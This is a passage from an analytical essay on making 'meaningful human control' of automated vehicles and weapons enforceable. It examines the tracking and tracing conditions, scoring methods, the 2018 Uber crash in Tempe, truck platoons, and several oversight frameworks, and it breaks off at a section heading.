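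A good record is not enough to pass the test, because the test concerns what would happen if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new pictures correctly. It was detecting snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

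They apply the test to both facts and reasons. If a lorry were coming, the car should detect it and wait. If the road authority had a reason to allow overtaking and replaced the solid line with a broken one, the car should change its behaviour. They require the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and people to be able to verify this. The condition applies however many devices and layers of software separate people from the outcome. Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which concerns whether a person can answer for that outcome.

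The definition is broader than it may seem. A car can disregard its passenger's wishes and still satisfy the definition by responding to the reasons of designers or lawmakers. A system can also satisfy it while serving a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that if a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict to carry out an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks her reasons. Engineers can also improve tracking without changing the machine, for example by building a separate cycle lane to remove the problem on the country road.

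### Three people and four manoeuvres

Suryana and colleagues assigned one reason to each of the three people in the scenario. They then compared four options for the car: staying behind the cyclist, or overtaking with a small, medium or large gap. A larger gap takes the car further into the opposite lane.

| Person | Reason | Best manoeuvre when this person's reason has most weight |
|---|---|---|
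| Policymaker | Cars should keep to their lane | Stay behind |
| Driver | The journey should not take longer than it needs to | Overtake with a small gap |
| Cyclist | Cars should leave enough room and not follow closely for long | Overtake with a large gap |

For each manoeuvre, they scored each person's reason between 0 and 1 at every moment and averaged the scores over time. If P, D and C are the averages for the policymaker, driver and cyclist, and p, d and c are their weights, which add up to 1, the manoeuvre's total score is:

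S = B × (pP + dD + cC)

B penalises unequal weights. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero, and is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone completely. But because B depends only on the weights, it multiplies the scores of all four manoeuvres by the same number for any given set of weights, so it cannot change which manoeuvre wins.

With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest, although it leaves the cyclist the least room of the overtaking manoeuvres, and staying behind scored lowest. This may be partly because the researchers made the policymaker's score fall gradually as the car crosses the line. If the formula measures distance in metres, a car that is one metre over still scores about 0.82. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might instead treat compliance as all or nothing. They also found that a small change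 in the weights can abruptly change which manoeuvre scores highest, and they do not say which weights are right.

### Intentions, plans and values

One way to avoid choosing numbers is to put the reasons in order. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) point out that a single movement of a car can have many explanations. A driver steers right to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a proximity scale. *Proximal* reasons, such as the intention to steer right, are simple and close in time to the movement. *Distal* reasons are more general and usually further away in time.

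The scale builds on the work of the traffic psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into three levels. The driver steers and brakes at the operational level, carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking at the tactical level, and plans the journey at the strategic level. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add norms and values beyond the strategic level. Norms and values typically belong to lawmakers and society, and the proximal reasons to drivers. On the country road, the scale starts with the intention to steer left, followed by the wish to pass the cyclist, the plan to arrive on time, the ban on crossing the line, and the concern for safety that motivates the ban.

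The scale helps to explain a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the driver-assistance system failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to its driver's proximal reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But it did not respond to his more distal plan to arrive safely, because it neither avoided the lorry nor detected that he was not ready to intervene. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes the car more responsive to distal reasons. A regulator who accepts this cannot measure control by counting how often a person touches the wheel.

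They offer a simple algorithm as an example of how a car could use the scale:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use two imaginary drivers to illustrate a policy that gives priority to more distal reasons. Lucy chooses to drive herself home in thick fog, and her car lets her do so until she is about to hit a wreck. It then steers around the wreck, because her plan to get home safely is more distal than her intention to go straight on. John comes across the same accident and wants to drive past. His car takes the controls from him, pulls over and tells him to help, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home. Many people who welcome the help Lucy gets would object to how the car treats John, although the same algorithm produces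 both results. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on this policy, and say that a different one could give more weight to the driver's freedom.

In the cyclist case, the algorithm seems to require the car to wait, since the ban on crossing the line is more distal than the passenger's plan to be on time. But the ban exists for safety, which is more distal still. If the road is clear and a car close behind makes the cyclist feel unsafe, concern for her safety may favour overtaking, and the same algorithm would then require the car to disregard the ban. The result therefore depends on whether the list of reasons includes the values behind the law.

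### Whose reasons count

The 2018 definition specifies only that the reasons must be human. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated car must always be able to comply with all traffic rules set by the public authority. They add that it should sometimes also follow unwritten conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's own interpretation of the rules. On the most natural reading, such a car would stay behind the cyclist.

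Specialists in automated driving seem to allow more exceptions. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They asked about a similar case with a cyclist, in which the passenger has an important meeting, the road has a double yellow line, and the opposite lane is empty. When discussing driving in general, several experts described obeying traffic law as a strict moral baseline, while others saw the law as a flexible guide. In the cyclist case, the experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about traffic law, depending on the context.

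In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) used the interviews to propose an order of priority. The safety of vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, comes before everything else. The safety of the traffic system and compliance with regulations are important but conditional. Other values, such as saving time, count only when they do not compromise safety. This order lets a car cross the line when obeying it would undermine a higher priority.

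The proposal is clear enough for engineers to work with, but the interviews cannot give it authority. The researchers found the experts through their professional networks and referrals, and 12 of the 18 were academics. Nobody chose them to represent cyclists or the public. Their answers are good evidence of which considerations a lawmaker should look at, but weaker evidence of how to rank them.

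A legislature has the authority to rank reasons, and at least one country has already settled this case. Britain's Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line in the middle of the road to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, if the road is clear. Under that rule, the policymaker's reason no longer conflicts with the driver's when the cyclist rides at 5 km/h. The conflict in the simulation therefore results partly from the assumption that a policymaker cares only about keeping cars in their lanes.

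### When the reasons leave the choice open

Even if everyone agreed on the list of reasons, the list might not settle what the car should do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't. Waiting behind the cyclist and overtaking her may be related in the same way. Few undecided people would choose to overtake just because it saved another ten seconds.

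Kozlovski argues that existing proposals for tracking do not solve this problem. One proposal is to ignore bad reasons, but good reasons can also conflict. Another is to give the car explicit moral limits, such as a ban on driving across lawns except in emergencies. This shortens the list of reasons, but the remaining reasons may not settle what the car should do. He also objects that giving each reason a value on the proximity scale assumes a common unit, which may not exist.

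His objection to common units applies more clearly to the numerical scores in the simulation than to the proximity scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that proximity is not an absolute value, and their algorithm only has to determine which of two reasons is more distal. But the scale may not rank every pair of reasons. The passenger's wish to pass now and the cyclist's wish for a wide gap are about equally close to the manoeuvre, so the scale gives no clear way to choose between them.

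Kozlovski describes two ways people might choose when reasons run out. They can make a vague standard more precise by picking one of several acceptable definitions, such as deciding that "enough room" means 1.5 metres. Or, on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view, they can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. Kozlovski leaves open whether either method would work for tracking. Commitment is hard to transfer to a car, which has no life of its own to shape. Some theorists would have a system make no recommendation in such cases, but a car behind a cyclist cannot abstain, because staying there is also a choice.

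Making the standard more precise suits a regulator much better. Safety and convenience do not determine whether a speed limit should be 30 km/h or 35, but lawmakers choose a figure and drivers can follow it. Regulators can likewise write a rule about the cyclist even though the reasons do not determine what it should be. However, an inspector could not work out the rule from the reasons alone, and two countries could adopt opposite rules without either making a mistake.

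### Tracking and doing the right thing

Veluwenkamp (2022) pointed out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as a passenger's belief that she is late for a meeting. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. If the meeting has moved to the afternoon without her knowledge, she has a motivating reason to hurry but no normative one.

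Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly about intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons than to normative ones. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons because guidance control does. A drug addict has motivating reasons, since she acts on a strong desire and a belief about what the drug will do, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it.

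If Veluwenkamp is right, the tracking condition may seem to require only that a system do the right thing. People's actual wishes would no longer matter in themselves, and it would be unclear what made the control *human*. "Do the right thing" would also be useless as a regulation, because a manufacturer couldn't tell from it what to build.

Supporters of the tracking condition can reply that guidance control requires only a moderate ability to respond to reasons. The thief has that ability and still does wrong, so a system could also satisfy the condition and sometimes act wrongly. This reply keeps tracking separate from right action but offers little reassurance about safety. A regulator should not approve a car that responds to oncoming lorries only in some circumstances. The more reliably the car must respond, the closer the requirement comes to demanding the right action every time.

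Normative reasons can also include people's wishes. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. A car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse, and Kozlovski doubts that it should. But an adult's choice of destination may itself be a normative reason to take him there. If so, the car can follow his choice without treating his plan as good. Somebody still has to decide which choices the car should follow, and the answer may differ for a passenger who tells it to squeeze past a cyclist.

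Veluwenkamp was more concerned with responsibility. Some reasons apply to everyone. The danger to the cyclist is a reason for the passenger, the programmer and the lawmaker alike, and traditional utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are like this. If they are right, a car that responds to the danger is not tracking any particular person, and its behaviour cannot show who is responsible for a crash. Veluwenkamp saw three options for defenders of the theory:

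- deny that all normative reasons apply to everyone;
- return to motivating reasons and find a new justification for the theory;
- leave the question of responsibility entirely to the tracing condition.

Veluwenkamp preferred to leave responsibility to the tracing condition. That would suit a regulator, who could write separate requirements for the machine's behavior and for the people who must answer for it. It would also require defenders of the theory to reconsider the case of a commander who orders an unlawful attack. Her weapon does what she wants but does not respond to the facts that count against the attack, so on his reading it would fail the tracking condition.

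### Which questions need a list of reasons

A regulator could answer two of the five enforceability questions without deciding whose reasons matter. The tracking condition applies to a system of carmakers, road authorities and road users, but a law can name the manufacturer as the party that must act. It can also specify the consequence of not complying, such as refusing to approve the model for sale.

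Regulators cannot specify what the manufacturer must do without a list of reasons and a way to rank or weigh them. A requirement to "respond to the relevant human reasons" could justify waiting behind the cyclist or overtaking her while leaving any of the three gaps.

The threshold also depends on the list. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking as a matter of degree, and a proposition accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that nobody will ever describe a system as "fully under meaningful human control". A regulator would therefore have to decide how much tracking is enough. In the simulation, the car looks for alternative manoeuvres when its score falls below 0.7. An inspector could easily check that figure, but it has no fixed meaning, because different weights or a harsher penalty for crossing the line would produce different scores for the same driving.

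A regulator could choose the test method in advance, but not the content of the tests. Following Nozick's theory, an inspector could change one fact at a time and observe whether the car's behaviour changes. The inspector could put a lorry in the opposite lane, replace the solid line with a broken one, or raise the cyclist's speed from 5 to 20 km/h. Suryana and colleagues suggest that approval authorities could use their scoring method without seeing the manufacturer's source code. But the inspector needs the list to know which changes should affect the car and which, such as the passenger's impatience, should not. If the list included the British rule, a car that crossed the solid line to pass the cyclist at both 5 and 20 km/h would fail.

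## Whether a person can answer for the outcome (tracing)

If a car crosses a solid line when it should have waited, it fails a tracking test, but that test does not identify who should answer for the failure. The tracing condition concerns that person. It applies before any accident, so a system can fail it even when nothing goes wrong.

### One person who meets every part

Philosophers already used the word "tracing" for cases in which someone loses control because of an earlier choice. A driver may be too drunk to steer, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink while knowing that he would drive. If somebody secretly drugged his tea, responsibility traces back to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to outcomes that involve several people and an autonomous machine. Their condition requires at least one person who:

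- helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system;
- understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have;
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may have legitimate moral reactions towards them, such as blame, because of what the system does and the role they hold.

The same person must meet all three parts, so a car fails the condition if only its engineers know its limits and only its drivers accept the blame.

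The words "in a position to understand" make the condition easier to meet. A commander who never opened the manual can meet it, because she could have read the manual and understood the weapon. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide whom to blame, since nobody should escape blame by refusing to read. But it does little to protect the people the weapon might hit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to protect them too. They say tracing should ensure that there are people "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent harm.

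Nobody has to know everything about the system. The two philosophers discuss an airline pilot whose aircraft can swerve by itself to avoid a collision. Pilots normally defer to this system in a split-second emergency, but they can override it. Before flying, the pilot has a duty to check, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and later finds that he cannot avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission. If he did his part but an engineer or inspector did not, responsibility traces back to the engineer or inspector. Designers must not make these checks impossible or unduly difficult.

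How much a person must understand is less clear. Kozlovski notes that the theory is deliberately vague about this so that it can apply to many kinds of system. Understanding could mean knowing how a system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. For weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could deactivate the weapon at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that a general can assess all this just because official procedures say so, but an examiner could at least ask about each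 item.

Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, say that a controller needs practical skill as well as knowledge of how the system works. In a discussion they report, 11 Dutch driving examiners said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand the assistance functions in the cars they buy. Some of the examiners doubted that people could learn to supervise automation. The group is too small to settle that question, but examiners have a professional view of what new drivers can learn.

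### Scoring the weakest link

An inspector would find it easier to compare systems if each had a score for tracing. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, divided such systems into components of the vehicle and the driver, so that an analyst could follow the chain of control through them. Calvert's group at Delft University of Technology also devised a scoring method called the evaluation cascade. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, an assessor gives each person involved a score on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top score, for four aspects:

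1. the exertion of operational control, meaning the physical driving;
2. the involvement of a human;
3. the ability to understand and use the system;
4. the ability to understand one's own moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect, the method keeps only the highest score that any person achieves. It then works down the list, carrying forward whichever is lower, the new score or the result so far. If H₁ to H₄ are the highest scores for the four aspects, the final score is:

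T = min(H₁, H₂, H₃, H₄)

The group applied this to a car that can switch between manual and automated driving. The first aspect scored 5, the second 4, and the third and fourth 2 each. The final score is the lowest of these, so the car scored 2 out of 5. It was easy to establish who or what was driving, but nobody understood well enough what the system would do in practice, or their own responsibility for it.

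Taking the lowest score is sensible, because a driver's excellent reflexes do not make up for her ignorance of what the car can't see. But the method takes the highest score for each aspect before it combines them, and this conflicts with the requirement that one person must meet every part. Suppose that a car scores 5 on the first two aspects, and that the assessor gives an engineer and a driver these invented scores for the other two:

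| Person | Understands the system | Understands own responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The cascade combines the 5 in the second column with the 5 in the third and gives the car full marks, even though the two scores belong to different people. The tracing condition is supposed to catch this split between knowledge and responsibility. Reversing the two steps solves the problem. The assessor first finds each person's lower score and then takes the highest of those, which gives 1. This result can never be higher than the cascade's, so whenever the two differ, the published method overstates the system's score.

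The scores also depend on who gives them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the assessment subjective and set no pass mark. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024) asked experts about using the cascade for robots that share tasks with firefighters. Most found it valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. But some thought it missed aspects of tracing, and one said that a human should still judge whether the condition is met, using the score as an indication. A developer could reasonably use a low score this way to find a problem early, but a regulator would struggle to defend refusing approval because one assessor gave a 2 when another might have given a 3.

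### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018 shows that knowledge, control and punishment can fall to different people. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's final report, the test car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking for false alarms, so it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

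The safety operator was looking down for much of that time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also found that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely reviewed their behaviour, though it had the means to. It criticised Arizona for having no process for reviewing the safety of such tests before they began.

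In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

| Party | Could they have prevented it? | Did they know the system's limits? | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
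| Safety operator | Yes, by watching the road | Knew that the car needed watching, but perhaps not exactly where it would fail | Three years' probation |
| Uber's managers and engineers | Yes, by changing the software, keeping two operators or checking on them | Had designed the delay in braking and could review the operators' behaviour | None |
| Arizona's officials | Yes, by setting conditions for the tests | Had no process for finding out | None |

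Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, applied the tracing condition to this crash and two involving Teslas. They worked from the NTSB's preliminary report on Tempe and concluded that nobody met the condition. The drivers could be expected to know that people might blame them. But people who only monitor a machine lose track of what is happening and react late, so Calvert and colleagues doubted that the drivers properly appreciated the system's ability to react or their own. The designers knew the system's limits, since their companies said publicly that a human had to supervise. But Calvert and colleagues thought the designers did not fully see themselves as responsible, because many companies had used disclaimers to protect themselves.

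The part about designers is doubtful. A company may publish a disclaimer because its staff expect people to blame them, and the condition requires only that someone be in a position to understand that people will blame them. Managers who test an unfinished car on public roads can surely foresee this if the car kills somebody. On that reading, some people at Uber probably met the tracing condition, and the death traces back to them at least as much as to the operator. Meeting the condition neither prevented the crash nor determined whom the prosecutors charged.

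### Blame for the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a position like the operator's. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it as a space in which people are blamed, and perhaps held legally liable, for something they could not control.

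The operator in Tempe fits this description only in part. She could have looked at the road, and doing so was her job. Her case resembles a crumple zone because she alone received a criminal penalty for a failure to which her employer had contributed. Although she was not innocent, her conviction does not prove that she had enough control.

*How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer, hypothetical case. Three lorries are driving in a platoon, and the second and third follow the first automatically at a short distance. Roadworks close the lane ahead. The driver in front expects the software to change lanes, realises late that it may not, and steers sharply out of the way. The manoeuvre is too abrupt for the second lorry to copy, so its software hands control back to its driver 1.5 seconds before the roadworks. That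 driver cannot react in time, and both following lorries crash.

Calvert and colleagues assess each person in turn. The driver in front misunderstood what the software would do. The drivers behind were watching properly but physically could not take over in time. The designers had built the system for a limited set of conditions, and the lorries had gone outside them. Someone or something was operating each lorry throughout, yet nobody had meaningful control, even before the roadworks came into view. If a court blamed the second driver because he was officially in charge for the last 1.5 seconds, he would be in a moral crumple zone.

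In a less serious example from the same study, the leading driver of another platoon decides on the spot to take an earlier exit than planned, hoping to avoid road closures. Some of the drivers behind notice, take over and stay on the planned route, while others follow him into a suburb and miss their delivery slot at a port. The manager blames everyone who arrived late because each of them could have steered away. Calvert and colleagues object that the followers had very little notice and that the system was built to respond to the leader's plans. The manager wrongly treats the followers' theoretical ability to steer away as control they had in practice.

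### Too weak and too strong

The tracing condition blocks the crudest form of scapegoating by a company. Kozlovski says that arbitrarily designating the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible for the Uber car would not achieve tracing. The person would need suitable training, and the system would have to make it technically possible for them to act on their responsibility.

The original definition of tracing mentions only understanding, so a person can satisfy it without having the power to prevent harm. For example, a junior engineer who helped to design a car's software might know that the car fails to recognise people outside crosswalks and that she will be blamed for it. If her manager overruled her objections and released the software, she would still satisfy the definition. To exclude her, the condition must also require that the person has the authority and time to act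 on what they know.

In another respect, the condition looks too strong. Thousands of people may contribute to a self-driving car, and its software may have learned its behaviour from data. If "understand" means to follow the system's inner logic, perhaps nobody understands it, in which case no such car could be under meaningful human control.

Kozlovski discusses a case, first described by Kevin Baum and colleagues, in which a personnel manager called Herbert rejects a job applicant called April because his company's software recommends it. The software is biased against Black women, but it is officially accredited, and Herbert has good reason to trust it. He cannot see how it reached its recommendation. Kozlovski argues that Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination in any of three senses: he did not know enough to deserve blame, he can explain why he followed the software but not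 why it recommended rejecting April, and the decision does not express his own values.

One response is to design the software to produce explanations of its recommendations. Kozlovski sees several obstacles. A recommendation may depend on thousands of small factors, no single one of which is the reason for it. The reasoning a language model writes out can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. And if two patients have equally reasonable claims to a donated organ, a doctor who learns only that the system favoured one of them for her age still cannot explain why the other patient did not get it. Santoni de Sio has himself written that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

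People can often learn what they need without knowing how a system works internally. Somebody at the software company could have found the bias by submitting pairs of applications that were identical except for details suggesting the applicant's race, and comparing the results. How much a person needs to understand depends on what they decide. Whoever releases hiring software needs to know whom it treats unfairly. A doctor who approves a single transplant has to justify that choice, so she needs to know much more about the individual case.

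The number of contributors is a harder problem, but the original paper contains a partial answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask in one place for at least one suitable person for the system, and in another for "every action" of the system to be traceable to the understanding of at least one person. The first requirement seems to call for a single person who understands the whole car, while the second allows different people to cover different parts of its behaviour. For example, an engineer could answer for how the car detects pedestrians, and a manager could answer for whether the operators are alert.

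The second version is more realistic for a large company, but also more demanding, because it leaves no part of the system uncovered. In the Tempe case, it would have required Uber to identify someone who understood how the car would respond to a person crossing away from a crosswalk, and who had the power to change that response. The main danger is that hazards will fall between two people's areas of responsibility. In the platoon, the driver in front and the designers each relied on the other to deal with the roadworks. A company would therefore also need someone to answer for how the parts fit together.

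Aviation has a precedent for giving such a person power. European rules require an aircraft maintenance company to appoint an accountable manager with the corporate authority to ensure that the necessary work is paid for and carried out. A junior employee who does not control the budget could not fill that post.

### What an inspector could check

With these repairs, much of the tracing condition becomes enforceable. The five enforceability questions show which parts a regulator could settle in advance.

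| Question | What a regulator could specify | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The maker or operator names a person for each major hazard and one for the whole system | Finding hazards that nobody listed |
| What is required? | Training, knowledge of the system's known failures, and written authority to stop or refuse its use | Deciding how much each role needs to know |
| At what threshold? | A pass mark in an examination, and a minimum time in which the person must be able to act | There is no natural pass mark for moral awareness |
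| Shown by what evidence? | Training records, examination results, job descriptions and logs of who approved what | Records can be complete while the work behind them is poor |
| With what consequence? | Suspension of the system's approval if a post is empty or its holder is unqualified | Deciding when to punish the person as well |

Data recorders in vehicles can add evidence about who was driving and when, but they cannot show whether that person understood what the car was about to do.

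Moral awareness would be the hardest part for inspectors to verify. A signed statement proves that someone received a document, but people often sign documents without taking them seriously. Under the weaker reading of the condition, though, it may be enough that the person could have understood their responsibility. A regulator can require companies to tell each named person, in plain language and before they start work, what they will have to answer for. An inspector can then ask some of these people what they would do if they discovered a fault.

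A company's conduct is better evidence than its statements. Its records may show whether a named person has ever delayed a release or withdrawn a car from the road, and how managers responded. Before the Uber crash, an inspector could have asked how often managers reviewed their safety operators' behaviour, and would have learned that they rarely did.

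## Proposals for turning the two conditions into requirements

An inspector can't check for tracking until somebody else decides which reasons count, or for tracing until somebody else decides how much a named person must know. Several researchers have tried to break the two conditions into smaller demands that a company could document. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), by a team of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers at Delft, is one of the most detailed attempts. It proposes four properties and applies them to two imaginary products.

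One product is a car that can complete a whole trip by itself, and its maker advertises this. The driver must still watch the road throughout and take over when an alert sounds, but the car does not check whether she is watching. The other product is a program that scores job applicants' video interviews on facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. It was trained on interviews with the employer's current staff and on their annual appraisals. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

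### Four properties

Carmakers already define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers to add moral limits, so that the domain covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. The developer would write down where a car may drive itself, which reasons matter there (such as safety, journey time and the independence of elderly passengers) and what the car should do when they conflict. The developer would also have to build the limits into the machine. Geofencing, for example, keeps a vehicle inside mapped boundaries, and some aircraft software blocks pilot commands that would take the plane beyond its operating limits.

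An inspector could reject a car that has no written domain or that keeps driving itself past the edge of its map, but would find it harder to reject one for having the wrong moral limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that these limits will stay blurred, because people disagree about them and they are hard to quantify. The employer in the hiring example might list reducing discrimination among its reasons and leave out the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. An inspector could object only if a law named that interest. The property therefore requires a company to list the reasons that tracking needs, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to decide what belongs on the list.

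The people and the machine also need compatible representations of the task, each other's limits and who is in charge. If the driver believes that the car is steering while the software has handed the steering to her, nobody is steering. The developer would record what each side has to know in each mode, along with tests of whether users understood it. An inspector could put ordinary drivers in the car, interrupt them at random moments and ask who should be watching the road. A regulator would have to decide how many wrong answers to allow. With the imaginary car, the inspector could find a fault from the advertisements alone, since they encourage a belief that contradicts the driver's actual duties.

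How a system represents people also matters. Designers must decide whether a self-driving car needs to represent only a pedestrian's position and path, or also her age and intentions. In hiring, the software has to measure "competence" as both the employer and the applicants understand it. A program trained on annual appraisals may have learned to predict what pleased past managers rather than competence. An inspector could ask how the employer defines competence for the job and reject the program if there is no evidence that its scores measure competence in that sense.

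For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a principle from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues on people and machines that share control:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for a task they have no authority over, or have authority they are unable to use. Responsibility, authority and ability have no common unit, so nobody can calculate whether one exceeds another, but an inspector can still find clear breaches. The developer would document who may intervene in each task, what training and tools they have, and how much time they get. If tests showed that drivers need six seconds to understand a situation and take over, and the car gave them three, the inspector could reject the car even if its manual gave the driver final authority. In the hiring example, a log might show that a manager with the authority to overrule the program approved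 200 recommendations in an hour, an average of 18 seconds for each, which is too little time to use that authority.

This property also corrects a weakness in the original tracing condition, which a junior engineer could satisfy by understanding a defect she had no power to fix.

The last property requires explicit links between what the machine does and what people decided. People who make decisions with moral implications should be aware of their responsibility for them, and anyone examining an outcome should be able to identify the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they think nobody could inspect tracing without it. The developer would keep a log of decisions about design, use and policy, with the reasons for each. An inspector could then pick one behaviour and trace it back to the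 decisions behind it, and the company would fail if it could not account for them. At Uber, the inspector might have asked who chose the one-second wait before braking and who accepted the risk to pedestrians.

Learned behaviour is harder to trace. If a neural network brakes late for people in dark clothes, probably nobody decided that it should. The behaviour then traces back to the people who chose the training data, tested the network and released it, so the inspector would have to examine those decisions instead.

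Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. Each property also comes in degrees, and deciding how much is enough takes what they call a "thorough qualitative and situated analysis". A regulator therefore has good grounds for refusing a system that completely lacks one of the properties, but needs thresholds from another source before approving a system that has a little of all four.

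### Other frameworks and a controllability specification

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) starts from the organisations around the machine. Calvert works in transport, but he intends his nine principles and his map of those organisations to apply to any autonomous system. The map places the user and any remote supervisor closest to the machine, then designers, trainers and the surroundings, then regulators and society.

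Two of Calvert's principles, redundancy and updating, cover matters that get little emphasis in the four properties. Redundancy means having a backup for when the joint control of user and machine fails, which Calvert notes was missing from the theory of meaningful human control. Updating covers changes to both the machine and its user. A manufacturer can change a system with new software, an instructor can retrain its user, and both machine and user may change as they gain experience, so an approval can go out of date. An inspector could require new evidence after every major update and reject a manufacturer with no plan for supplying it. Calvert admits that the tracking condition is harder to capture in his framework, and he leaves developers to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system.

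He also reviews the Comprehensive Human Oversight framework, in which Verdiesen and colleagues divide control over autonomous weapons by layer and by time. The technical layer is the weapon itself, the socio-technical layer is the people working with it, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise them. Each layer has tasks before, during and after use, which makes a grid of nine boxes where an empty box marks a gap in control. When Verdiesen and colleagues filled in the grid from the academic literature, they found no institutional oversight while a weapon is in use. The Dutch armed forces have a targeting process for that period, but no independent body monitors it. An inspector could reject a plan with an empty box, though a full grid would not prove that each mechanism works.

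*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) focuses on the people closest to the weapon. Kwik divides control into awareness, weaponeering (roughly, matching the weapon to the target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. Calvert objects that this framework is almost entirely about the operator, although many other people can influence a weapon.

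A technical specification from two international standards bodies, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), comes closest to something engineers can test. It treats a system as controllable if it meets two conditions:

- it can represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it;
- it can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

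(Car safety standards use "controllability" differently, to mean the likelihood that people can avoid harm after a fault.) The specification also covers what handing over control requires, including time. It defines an "out of control state" as one in which a system is unsafe and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. Testers could cut a machine's radio link and see whether it enters that state.

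These conditions are only the technical groundwork for human oversight, as the specification acknowledges. The Xiaomi SU7 arguably met both in outline, since it warned the driver and accepted her steering and braking. One program supervising another could also qualify, because ISO/IEC define the controller as an authorised person "or another external agent".

An inspector would look for different faults depending on which framework she used. Suppose an autonomous weapon loses its radio link after launch. With the ISO/IEC specification, she would check whether the weapon ended up in a safe state. With the oversight grid, she would ask which institution was supervising the mission when the link failed, and with Calvert's map, she would examine the operator's training and the maker's updates. With the four properties, she would ask whether anyone should have used the weapon where an enemy was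 likely to jam it, and who made that decision. None of these frameworks specifies how often the link is allowed to fail.

### How two US departments defined control

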